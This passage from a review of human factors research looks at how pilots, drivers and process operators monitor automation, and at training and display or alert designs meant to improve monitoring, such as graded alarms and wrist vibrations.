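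Dill and Young found more frequent checking. Flying pilots looked at the mode annunciations about every 9.5 seconds, and monitoring pilots about every 4.1 seconds. But pilots looked slightly less often in the five seconds before and after a mode change than during the rest of the flight, so the change did not seem to draw their eyes. A pilot who looks later sees only the new mode and has to remember the old one to know that it has changed.

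Björklund's and Dill's groups counted how often pilots looked, and the 747-400 study suggests that many of those looks would not have led to understanding. The share of mode changes that pilots check is therefore an upper limit on the share they understand from the annunciation.

### Seeing a hazard and leaving it to the car

The pilots who left "VNAV ALT" engaged had to interpret a line of text, whereas the drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) faced a plainly visible object on the road. In three test-track experiments, a total of 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The driver had to steer or brake to avoid it.

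Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers expected the car to deal with it and did not understand that they had to act.

Waiting to see what the car will do can be enough to cause a crash. At 72 kilometres an hour, a car travels 20 metres every second, so a driver who waits one second for it to brake has 20 metres less in which to stop.

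The crash rate might be different on a public road. Some participants may have assumed that the experimenters would not let them hit anything dangerous, and a garbage bag may not have seemed worth avoiding. Even if so, the result would be just as relevant to the limits of eye tracking, because the drivers were looking where any supervisor would want them to look.

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. Drivers who had high trust in the automation responded late or not at all, and they were the only ones who crashed. This supports the idea that expectation caused the delay, although an association with trust cannot prove it.

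A comparison with manual driving suggests the same. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which people drove manually and with automation that steered and controlled speed under their supervision. With the automation, they began to brake or steer later and came closer to a collision. There was little sign that they were slower to look at the hazards, and the one difference in the time to first fixation could have been due to chance. Most of the delay therefore seems to have arisen after they had looked at the hazard.

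### What eye tracking can and cannot show

Eye tracking gives its clearest evidence when a person does not look at something. A pilot who never looked at the mode annunciation almost certainly did not read it there, but one who never looked at the airspeed or altitude may still have detected a rapid change in peripheral vision. The timing of looks can also show how long an operator left an instrument unchecked, or whether they looked soon after a change.

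Eye-tracking records are much harder to interpret when the operator does look at a display. The operator may be thinking about a holiday, or working out what a controller has just said over the radio. Some researchers hope to detect when an operator's mind is elsewhere from microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that occur during a fixation. Their rate appears to fall as a task becomes more mentally demanding and to rise when it requires close visual attention. Sarter notes that the method needs more validation, and that it requires an eye tracker that takes about 1,200 measurements a second. Ficarella and colleagues' tracker took 120, and Dill and Young's took 50.

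Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures, each of which has its own weaknesses.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements around an event | Whether and when the operator looked | A look may not lead to awareness |
| Hiding the display and asking for a reading | Whether the operator knows the current value | Interrupts the work and may suggest what to watch |
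| Comments made during the task | What the operator has noticed and how they interpret it | Silence may not mean that they missed it |
| Questions about how the system works | Whether the operator could have understood the display | People may not use what they know |
| Actions on the controls | Whether the operator responded correctly | A wrong action does not show what caused it |

Mumaw and Billman suggest that taking the right action may be the best single sign of attention and awareness, because a pilot normally has to get every earlier step right first. This only holds in scenarios where a pilot cannot succeed by doing nothing. The false annunciations in the 747-400 study did not meet this condition, since the aircraft flew correctly whether or not the pilot noticed them. The "VNAV ALT" problem did, because a pilot who did nothing would miss the descent.

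## Training operators to monitor

A supervisor may check automation too rarely because they do not expect it to fail, because other work seems more urgent, or because they do not know what a reading should be. Trainers have tried to correct all three problems, and some have tried to teach eye movements directly. Most of the experiments are small, and they measure success in different ways, from multiple-choice answers to errors in a flight simulator.

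### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Someone who has only seen an automated system work has little reason to doubt it beyond a trainer's warning. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin tested whether experiencing a failure is more effective than hearing about one. Their participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. To check the aid, participants had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which showed its reading for ten seconds. The researchers could count these checks from the recorded clicks, without an eye tracker.

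Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 trainees to rare failures of a diagnostic aid, and those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. Still, 21 percent of all the trainees accepted a wrong diagnosis, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) also found that trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not check the system more often when there was no alarm.

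In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They warned two groups that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During practice, one group's aid missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave participants feedback on how well they had detected faults. The other group's aid worked perfectly. Both groups then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

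Eighty percent of those who had only received the warning failed to catch that fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed faults. The experienced group had also looked up more readings when no alarm was showing, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 percent of participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups.

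The benefit was therefore specific to the kind of failure people had experienced. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the operator relies on. Such training is practical for an aid that only raises alarms and diagnoses faults, but an airliner's automation can fail in far more ways than a trainer could demonstrate.

The warned group learned much the same thing from one failure of the aid during the work itself. When the aid missed another fault, 22 percent of them failed to catch it, compared with 18 percent of the group that had seen the aid fail in training. The training was mainly valuable because people saw the aid fail for the first time during practice, which matters most where a first failure at work could be fatal.

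It is less clear how long the lesson lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, the aid gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of a work session. It then correctly diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults before giving every student a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Accepted the error, with an earlier failure | Accepted the error, without one |
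|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Overall, the earlier failure cut acceptance from 20 percent to 5 percent. Nearly all of that difference came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, or about two hours of work, the two groups made almost the same number of errors. The numbers are too small to establish that the protection had faded, and the group with an earlier failure kept checking slightly more throughout the two hours, looking up 97 percent of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92 percent for the other group.

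Five of the 11 people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Most of those five seem to have taken in little of what they saw, so teaching people only to open the right displays will not prevent all such errors. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but they also show that experiencing failures can make the errors much less common.

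Practice with failures could also make people check too often. In the experiment with missed faults, the aid missed one fault in five during practice and one in seven afterwards, so practice gave people a roughly accurate idea of how often the aid would miss a fault. But a trainee who sees a failure in every session may greatly overestimate how often the real system fails. Trainers should explain how rare a failure is when they demonstrate it.

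### Practising how to divide attention

Operators who expect a failure may still be too busy to look for it. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks together while the trainer keeps changing which one matters most. Studies by Gopher, Weil and Siegel (1989) and by Kramer, Larish and Strayer (1995) suggest that this can help people learn to divide their attention between tasks. Operators might learn from it how much they can neglect a manual task for a few seconds without harm, but they would still need a reason to spend those seconds checking an automated system that almost always works.

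Other attempts to train people to manage competing tasks have had little success. Mumaw and colleagues review three experiments in which Bolstad and others taught private pilots skills such as task switching, checklist use and planning. Trained pilots improved more than untrained pilots on five of 45 measures of situation awareness and less on two. About two differences would be expected by chance in 45 comparisons.

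In a 2011 experiment by Suzanne Kearns, 36 private pilots received either no training or one of two 90-minute courses in situation awareness and workload management. Pilots on one course practised by flying a simple simulator, while those on the other watched videos and imagined themselves flying. In a later simulator test, both courses improved situation awareness by similar amounts, but neither improved workload management. This suggests that people can learn what to pay attention to without getting better at handling several tasks at once.

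### Training eye movements

Trainers can also target eye movements directly, but the earlier experiment by Bellenkes showed that people may abandon an expert's scan as soon as the cues for it stop. Froger and colleagues (2018) tried to teach the simpler habit of looking at a display low in the field of view for no more than two seconds at a time. Participants had six two-minute training sessions. For one group, the display disappeared after two seconds, while another group received a signal but could keep looking.

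The groups broke the two-second rule about equally often when the training aids were first removed. A day later, people whose display had disappeared broke it less often than an untrained group. However, no group performed better on the tasks. Short training can therefore change people's viewing habits for at least a day, but the experiment gave no evidence that the change helped them monitor.

Mumaw and colleagues doubt that training pilots where to look is relevant or feasible, and think trainers should teach them how the aircraft works. Their case is strongest for experienced pilots, who already know where the instruments are. A beginner who has not learned to include the airspeed in a scan may still benefit from practising it.

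### A one-hour lesson in anticipation

NASA researchers built a lesson around the sensemaking cycle, in which a pilot asks a question, finds the relevant reading and compares it with what they expect. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) tested the lesson on 19 first officers from a major US airline, who had a median of 7,000 flight hours.

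Each participant flew two descents in a Boeing 737 simulator, took the one-hour lesson and then flew two more, always as the monitoring pilot. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made deliberate mistakes, such as choosing the wrong automation mode or asking for flaps when the aircraft was flying too fast. Other problems included a wrong altimeter setting and a false glide path. The four flights included 15 problems, and participants could show they understood each one by taking a specific action, such as correcting the captain or asking the controller for help. The researchers scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal).

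During the lesson, each pilot worked through slides with a trainer and drew a diagram of the cycle. Each pilot also watched a clip of someone else monitoring part of the same route and described what that person should have done. The pilots then thought of things they needed to know during a descent and worked out where to find the answers. The trainers did not teach a scan pattern.

The average score rose from 2.80 before the lesson to 3.23 after it. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The group successfully handled 80 problems before the lesson and 103 after it, with almost the same number of opportunities. They did not resolve problems any faster.

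The improvement was statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the lesson caused it. The pilots had practised on two similar flights and may have learned from them. They had also seen the captain make several mistakes, which gave them a reason to watch him more closely. Those with the lowest initial scores improved most, but if bad luck had lowered those scores, some of that improvement would be expected without training.

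The results also differed between the two airports. About half the pilots flew to Washington Dulles before the lesson and to Las Vegas afterwards, while the others did the reverse.

| Problems | Average score of pilots who met them before the lesson | Average score of pilots who met them after it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight on flights to Dulles | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Seven on flights to Las Vegas | 3.17 | 3.19 |

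Pilots who had taken the lesson did no better on the Las Vegas flights than pilots who had not. The Las Vegas problems may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement, and each row compares different people. There was no statistically reliable difference in benefit between the two orders, but nearly all the apparent gain came from one set of problems, so the result needs replication with new flights.

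The researchers had usable eye-movement data for 17 pilots and saw no obvious change after the lesson. This is consistent with the lesson teaching pilots to interpret readings better. But the eye tracker could reliably distinguish only whole displays, so the researchers would not have known if a pilot had started looking at airspeed instead of attitude on the same screen.

Billman and colleagues also examined four problems that depended on particular displays. Pilots who succeeded seemed to vary where they looked from problem to problem more than those who failed, as the sensemaking account predicts, but few pilots failed any of these problems.

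### Switching off the flight director

The same study tested whether pilots would look around more if the monitoring pilot's flight director, a steering cue on the attitude indicator, was turned off. The monitoring pilot does not have to steer during an automatic approach, and some instructors would prefer that pilot to scan a wider range of information. The researchers turned off the flight director on half the flights and expected pilots to spend less time looking at the primary flight display during the final approach.

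The trend went the other way. Pilots spent 49 percent of the final approach looking at the display with the flight director off and 41 percent with it on, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In both cases, they looked away from the display for about two seconds at a time on average. Switching off the flight director made no difference to how well pilots handled the planned problems, but those problems did not occur during the final approach.

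These results give no reason to turn off the flight director to make pilots look elsewhere in the cockpit. They also do not show whether pilots scanned more widely within the display. Without a steering cue, pilots may have relied more on the display's other readings to judge whether the aircraft was on course, which would explain the extra time.

### Web courses and their transfer to flight

Airlines often prefer web courses, which pilots can take without a simulator. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) used the crash of flight 1951 to show why anticipation matters. Their tutorial taught pilots to ask whether a descent was going as expected, spot problems several route segments ahead and tell the other pilot what to watch.

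Thirty-eight airline pilots, half of them captains, completed an assessment, then the tutorial, and a second assessment two days later. The researchers used two versions of a multiple-choice test and swapped their order for about half the pilots. On the 15 questions in each version that covered the tutorial, the average score rose from 53.9 to 80.0 percent. All but one pilot improved.

Pilots improved most on the tutorial's core concepts, by about 34 percentage points, and they were unlikely to have met these concepts before. They improved by 21 points on managing the aircraft's height and speed and by 17 on communication. Some of the overall improvement therefore probably came from learning the tutorial's own terms and ideas, which may or may not help a pilot notice a problem in flight.

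The study had no comparison group. The assessments also included longer exercises, such as preparing a descent briefing, and doing them once may have helped pilots the second time. The researchers plan to test a group that takes both assessments without the tutorial. They have not yet tested transfer to a simulator, which they consider the most important open question.

An earlier trial did test pilots in a simulator. In *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots*, Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet (2014) gave 44 helicopter pilots either an e-learning course or another activity before two simulated flights. Those who took the course averaged 92.8 percent on a knowledge test, compared with 47.7 percent for the others, and showed up to 150 percent more monitoring behaviours in the simulator. The researchers did not test the pilots beforehand, so the comparison depends on the two groups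 having started with similar skills.

Training pilots to monitor more does not necessarily make them fly better. Mumaw and colleagues describe Potter's 2011 thesis, which may concern part of the same trial. In the thesis, a web course taught helicopter pilots to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from a target altitude. Pilots who took the course made more of these calls in the simulator, but they missed their assigned altitudes as often, and by as much, as pilots who did not. Each group had only 11 pilots, so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

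### Training whole crews

The European ESSAI project provides better-controlled evidence from airline pilots. Its researchers gave eight two-pilot crews lessons in situation awareness and threat management, followed by two simulator flights with detailed video debriefings. Another eight crews received standard simulator training. Before the training, both groups were about equally good at noticing, understanding and anticipating events in a simulated flight. Afterwards, only the ESSAI crews had improved. The study cannot show which part of the training caused the improvement.

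Holt, Boehm-Davis and Hansberger (2001) combined training with new procedures at a regional airline. Crews in one fleet learned to agree on a monitoring plan, including what each pilot would say aloud, and the airline wrote these steps into its manuals. Crews in another fleet received the usual teamwork training. After a year, crews in the first fleet did better on several parts of their simulator evaluations and checks during ordinary flights.

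A shorter follow-up at a major airline suggests that the new procedures were important. Crews who learned the briefing method separately, with no change to their normal procedures, did worse than both crews whose procedures included the method and crews with standard training.

### Comparing the results

The results look less consistent when test scores, looking behaviour and performance are separated. A dash means that the results described here do not include that outcome.

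| Training | Knowledge test | Looking, checking or calling out | Handling the task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with missed faults | – | More checks | Far fewer errors at the first missed fault | A warning |
| Two-second limit on looks | – | Fewer long looks after a day | No improvement | No limit training |
| NASA's one-hour lesson | – | No obvious change | Modest improvement | Same pilots before the lesson |
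| NASA's web tutorial | 26 points higher | – | – | Same pilots before the tutorial |
| Helicopter web courses | 45 points higher | More monitoring behaviours and altitude calls | No fewer altitude errors | Untrained pilots |
| ESSAI | – | – | Better awareness of events | Standard training |
| Monitoring built into procedures | – | – | Better evaluations and flight checks | Another fleet |

The largest gains are on knowledge tests, which least resemble an operator's work. In the helicopter training, trainees gained a lot of knowledge and showed more of the behaviour that trainers wanted, but their flight performance did not measurably improve. After NASA's one-hour lesson, performance was somewhat better, but gaze did not visibly change. Test scores and eye-movement records are therefore not safe substitutes for giving trainees a problem and seeing whether they catch it.

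There is little evidence on retention. NASA tested pilots on the same day as the one-hour lesson and two days after the web tutorial, whereas airline pilots can go months between training sessions. The regional airline's crews still did better after a year, but they had been using the new procedures on every flight, so they did not have to remember a lesson that long.

Mumaw and colleagues found few studies of monitoring training for pilots, and most of the directly relevant ones were from the 1990s or early 2000s. They concluded that trainers should help pilots understand the situation, manage their tasks and communicate, and that telling them to stay vigilant will not work. They favoured teaching the concepts first, then briefing pilots, having them fly in a simulator and debriefing them. They considered the regional airline study the best evidence that training can improve monitoring across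 a fleet, but only in combination with new procedures.

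## Designing displays and alerts that guide attention

Designers can also change where operators look by changing the display. The SEEV model suggests two rules. Salience should match value, so that the most important items are also the most conspicuous. Sources that an operator needs together should be close together, because each extra movement of the eyes or head discourages checking. Based on their dial experiments, Eisma and colleagues recommended a version of the first rule, that designers make task-critical elements salient.

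### A display that rarely changes but matters

A mode display is a hard case for both rules. To apply the rule about closeness, a designer can count how often operators move their eyes between each pair of displays, then look for the layout with the smallest total distance,

Σ nᵢⱼdᵢⱼ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of moves per hour between displays i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Suppose three displays stand in a row, 10 degrees apart. Pilots move their eyes between the flight path and the airspeed 300 times an hour, and between the mode display and each of the others 20 times. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The total is 6,400 degrees with the mode display in the middle and 3,600 with it at one end, next to the flight path. A designer who minimised eye movement would therefore put the mode display at the edge, where pilots are more likely to miss a change.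 Showing the mode on the instruments that pilots already check avoids this problem.

The rule about salience is hard to apply because some mode changes are more informative to pilots than others. In Björklund and colleagues' simulator study, the pilots themselves caused more than half of the changes. A pilot who has just selected a mode mainly needs confirmation, whereas a change the automation makes by itself may surprise the pilot. If both produce the same bright signal, pilots will learn that the signal usually means nothing new.

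A designer could reserve the stronger signal for changes the pilot did not command. That would have helped with "RETARD" on flight 1951 but not with "VNAV ALT" in the 747-400 study, because the pilots triggered that mode by entering a new altitude, without intending its effect on the descent. A computer could catch such cases only if it compared the new mode with the rest of the flight plan.

### Putting mode information on the instruments

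On a Boeing 777, a pilot may need five steps to find out from the mode annunciations whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. The pilot reads the autothrottle mode and works out whether it controls speed, since some modes only hold a thrust setting. If it does not, the pilot reads the pitch mode, works out whether that mode controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and checks that the autopilot is engaged. The airspeed is shown in another part of the screen.

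In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler design that kept the mode text and added a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 flight hours watched a recorded approach to London Gatwick with and without the border. The participants called out every change in the mode text and, to keep them busy, every change of 10 knots or 100 feet.

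Participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without them. If each field counts separately, the published sequence contains six changes, so the rates would be 80 and 58 percent. With the borders, participants also made more and shorter fixations and rated the task as less mentally demanding. Their gaze was concentrated on the bordered numbers, but with the ordinary display it was scattered around the mode text.

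The borders made changes easier to notice, at least for people who knew that changes were coming. The study did not test whether the borders made the modes easier to understand, because participants only had to report that the text had changed. Pilots in the 747-400 study often looked at a mode without acting on it, and a border would help them only if it made the mode's effect clearer. It might for airspeed, since a missing border has a simple meaning. But a border would not have shown that an aircraft in "VNAV ALT" was going to miss its descent.

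Another weakness of the design is that the border disappears when the automation stops controlling the speed. Gore and colleagues' simulations suggest that pilots are more likely to miss a signal that disappears than one that appears. On flight 1951, the loss of a green border would have marked when the engines went to idle. The crew could still have noticed the missing border later, but only by looking at the airspeed and remembering that it should have one.

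NASA researchers took the opposite approach, adding a signal when the automation stops controlling speed directly. *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness of Aircraft System* (Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues) describes white X-shaped markers that then appear above and on both sides of the airspeed scale. Twenty-six airline pilots flew in two-person crews in a simulator resembling a Boeing 787. In some scenarios, the autothrottle disconnected silently and the aircraft slowly lost speed until a pilot mentioned the airspeed or added thrust.

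In one example, this took 49 seconds. The flying pilot spent 23 of them looking out of the window, 16 on other displays and 10 on the primary flight display. The pilot's gaze fell on the markers, yet the aircraft slowed from 225 to 200 knots before anyone acknowledged the problem. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the pilot either had too little training with the markers or saw them without processing them. One case cannot establish how well the markers work, but it does show that it is not always enough to put a signal beside the right number and make it appear instead of disappear.

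### Touch and peripheral vision

A signal that operators must look at directly competes with everything else they need to see. Sound avoids that competition, but pilots already have to listen to the radio and to each other. *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues to Support Task and Interruption* (Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, 2009) cites a flight-deck simulation in which pilots made far fewer errors on listening tasks when an interrupting instruction from air traffic control appeared as text than when they heard it.

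Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter (1999) tested touch as an alert instead. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed mode by itself. A third had only the usual visual signals, a third had only a vibration on the wrist, and the rest had both. Those with only visual signals noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one event, pilots with the vibrating device responded in about two seconds instead of five, and for most others they were about one second faster.

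The wrist vibrations that signaled mode changes did not noticeably interfere with pilots' other work. Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that pilots tracked the flight path and detected traffic as well with the vibrations as with the ordinary display. The advantage of touch was greatest when pilots were busiest, managing the automation. One kind of mode change triggered a vibration on the inner wrist and the other kind triggered one on the outer wrist, and pilots confused the two in only 7 of 168 cases.

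Each group had seven people, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The pilots sometimes missed vibrations on an arm they were using for something else, such as moving the controls. Vibration from a real aircraft could also mask the signal.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested two signals for peripheral vision: a more conspicuous version of the ordinary mode annunciation, and a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Both helped pilots detect mode changes without making them worse at their other tasks, and pilots confused the colours that marked the two kinds of change only once in 576 transitions. But under heavy load they still missed a considerable number of changes, and vibration worked better.

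Sarter attributes part of this difference to the moving, similarly coloured background of a modern flight deck, which the green-box study had shown to weaken new visual signals. A vibration on the wrist has much less to compete with, as long as designers use touch sparingly. If every system in a cockpit had its own vibration, the vibrations would compete with one another. Pilots might also become slower to notice signals in other senses, because people detect a cue better in the sense where they expect it and worse in the others.

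### What an operator needs to know before switching

A busy operator needs to decide whether to stop for an alert, but an ordinary alert gives little basis for deciding. Sarter's *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference and Attention* describes this paradox, which David Woods identified in 1995. The operator has to interrupt the current task and look at the alert to find out whether the interruption was worthwhile.

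Woods's solution was to let people evaluate an alert before they turn to it, which he called preattentive reference. Operators should be able to notice the signal while continuing other work, learn something about what has happened and how much it matters, and make this judgment without looking directly at the signal. The mode-change vibrations met the first requirement but only slightly met the second, since pilots could distinguish two kinds of change but could not tell from the vibrations whether a particular change was urgent.

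Hameed and colleagues tested a richer signal on 30 engineering students. The students judged whether sums on a screen were correct, and on half of the trials a cue signaled that a water-supply system also needed attention. The cue was a flashing circle above the sums in one session and a vibration on one of three fingers in another. Both kinds of cue conveyed three facts about the water-supply task.

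| Information | How the cue conveyed it | Correct interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the system needed attention | Left, middle or right position | 95% |
| Importance | About 1, 5 or 15 pulses a second | 88% |
| Time the task would take | Cue lasting about 3 or 6 seconds | 83% |

Students detected 99.2 percent of both kinds of cue, compared with 83.3 percent of small exclamation marks that appeared over an icon in a third session. They were told to always switch to important tasks, to use their own discretion for moderately important ones, and to never switch to unimportant ones. When they interpreted the importance correctly, they switched to 93 percent of the important tasks, 47 percent of the moderately important ones and 1 percent of the unimportant ones, so they could use the information while working on something else.

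The cues slightly reduced students' accuracy in judging sums. Students judged 93.8 percent correctly on trials with a flashing circle and 97.4 percent on trials without one. With vibrations, the difference was about one percentage point.

The experiment is less informative about whether knowing a task's importance improves decisions, because students who saw the exclamation mark never had to decide whether to switch. They probably detected their cue less often because the mark was small, rather than because it lacked information. The students also kept their hands still and their eyes on the middle of the screen, which made both kinds of cue easy to detect.

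The results suggest a limit on how much a designer can put into one signal. Students interpreted all three facts correctly 71 percent of the time, about what would be expected if their errors were independent (0.95 × 0.88 × 0.83 = 0.69). A fourth fact that people interpreted correctly 85 percent of the time would lower this to about 60 percent. In this experiment, students ignored the expected duration when deciding whether to switch, so removing it would have simplified the signal with little effect on their decisions.

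In a study that Sarter summarises, Ho and colleagues had 48 people do a demanding air traffic control task while other tasks waited. People who automatically received information about how urgent a waiting task was, and whether it involved looking or listening, did better at air traffic control, even though they had to look away briefly to use the information on the screen.

The timing of an interruption also matters. In *Multimodal Communication*, Sarter describes a 1999 comparison by McFarlane. People made fewer errors on a continuous task when they could negotiate when to be interrupted, but they sometimes put off the interrupting task too long. Immediate interruptions got prompt responses but caused more errors on the continuous task. An aircraft stall warning should therefore interrupt immediately, but an operator can reasonably postpone a routine message.

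### False alarms and graded alerts

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose an automated monitor checks an engine 10,000 times and a fault is present on 10 of those checks. The evidence for a fault averages 0 when there is none and 3 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A designer who wants to catch most faults might set the alarm to sound whenever the evidence exceeds 2. That alarm would catch 8.4 faults on average, but only 3.6 percent of alarms would be real.

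A display can instead grade its warnings by the strength of the evidence. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a "likelihood alarm display" of this kind in 1988, which might show a failure as possible, probable or certain. The table divides the same alarms into three grades, using cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4.

| Warning | Real faults | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
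| Possible | 3.4 | 214 | 1.6% |
| Probable | 3.4 | 13 | 21% |
| Nearly certain | 1.6 | 0.3 | 83% |
| All warnings together | 8.4 | 227 | 3.6% |

If missing a fault is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, the operator should respond whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 percent, which is true of every warning in the table. If the operator becomes so busy that an unnecessary check is ten times as bad as before, the cutoff rises to 10 percent. The operator should then ignore every ungraded alarm, because only 3.6 percent are real. With graded warnings, the operator can ignore only the "possible" ones and respond to the other 18 or so, which include five of the ten faults.

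Raising an ungraded alarm's threshold to 3 would catch the same five faults, but the alarm would then miss faults that the operator could easily have checked in a quiet period. Grading is useful because the operator knows how busy they are, which the designer cannot know in advance. This fits Sarter's report that, under high workload, likelihood alarms were better than ordinary alarms at helping people decide when to interrupt their work.

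The example also shows how false alarms can justifiably destroy trust. A busy operator who ignores an alarm that is wrong 96 times out of 100 may be acting sensibly, although an investigator may call it complacency if the ignored alarm turns out to be real. Making the alarms more informative would do more good than telling the operator to take every alarm seriously.

In a driving simulation by Lee and colleagues (2004), which Sarter also describes, collision warnings became stronger as the danger increased. Drivers with these graded warnings kept a greater safety margin than drivers with ordinary ones, trusted the warnings more, and responded inappropriately to fewer nuisance alarms. Although the graded system produced more alerts, drivers did not find it more annoying, and they did not get used to the alerts and stop responding. An operator may tolerate a frequent signal if it is mild when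 the danger is small. It is unclear whether that tolerance would last through years of driving, since a simulator session gives people little time to tire of a warning.

False alarms and missed faults probably damage monitoring in different ways. In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen an aid miss faults became more careful only about missed faults. By the same logic, an operator who has experienced only false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm but still trust that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. If a designer then raised the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, the absence of an alarm would become a less reliable sign that nothing is wrong, and the operator might not notice.

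### Systems that recommend where to look

A computer can work out which task the operator should attend to next, instead of signalling that something has happened. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple* (2010), using simulated robots that searched a building for 22 objects. The operator had eight minutes to send robots in, help them pick up the objects and get them out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

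People needed help in the first experiment. Sixteen participants scored best with four to six robots and worse with eight. They could have left two of the eight idle, but only three used fewer robots than they had. Most sent too many into the building and could not get them all out during the last minute.

Crandall and colleagues then built a simulation from the participants' records. It represented how long people spent helping a robot, what happened to robots they neglected, and how long they took to choose the next robot. The researchers tried different orders of priority in the simulation and found one that should have produced a higher score. It specified which kind of robot the operator should help first in each minute.

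In a second experiment, 12 people managed eight robots in three ways. They chose robots themselves, received recommendations they could ignore, or had the computer select the robot. They could reject the computer's selections, but most never did. Average scores did not differ significantly, though they were slightly lower when the computer selected the robot.

Some of the reasons would apply to many such systems. The researchers had upgraded a computer between the experiments, which made the scroll wheel more sensitive and cut the time for one visual search task from 20 to 15 seconds. That was enough to make the original predictions unreliable. People also behaved differently when the computer chose the robot. They needed more time to work out what it was doing, and spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose freely. The researchers had assumed in their simulation that this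 time would stay the same.

Eight of the 12 participants liked the optional recommendations best, and eight liked the computer's selections least. Several said that a recommendation had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed. Participants followed the optional recommendations about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent agreement when they saw no recommendations. However, they reported the lowest workload when the computer chose.

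Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Participants' preferences support this conclusion better than their scores do, because an experiment with 12 participants could have missed a moderate difference in performance. The researchers also did not deliberately introduce wrong recommendations, so the study cannot show how often people would have followed an obviously bad one.

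Suppose a correct recommendation saves g seconds and a wrong one costs l seconds. If people follow every recommendation, they gain on average only when the share of correct recommendations is greater than

l / (g + l).

If the computer saves 2 seconds when it is right and loses 6 when it is wrong, it must be right more than 75 percent of the time to save time overall. The extra 1.6 seconds needed to get to know an unfamiliar robot would reduce the saving to 0.4 seconds and raise the loss to 7.6, so the computer would then have to be right more than 95 percent of the time. An attention-directing system may therefore need to be much more accurate than first seems necessary, particularly where the operator must understand a situation before acting.

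Letting people reject recommendations protects them only if they can recognise the bad ones, and the Berlin students often missed wrong diagnoses. A recommendation that includes its reason, such as "robot 4 has found an object and is waiting", gives the operator something to check at a glance, unlike "go to robot 4".

### Changing the task instead of the display

Some researchers have tried to change the supervisor's job so it depends less on noticing rare failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Comparison groups left the automation on throughout.

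All groups detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a period of manual control detected significantly more failures afterward than before. A short return to manual work can therefore improve monitoring after the automation resumes.

The reason is less clear. Handling the gauges may have refreshed people's memory of what abnormal readings looked like. It also required them to look at the gauges regularly, which could have built a habit that lasted into the next period. Or it may have reminded them how often malfunctions occur, since they had to deal with every one during manual control. If the last explanation is right, the benefit depends on malfunctions occurring during the manual period, and a pilot who briefly flies by hand without any might gain little.

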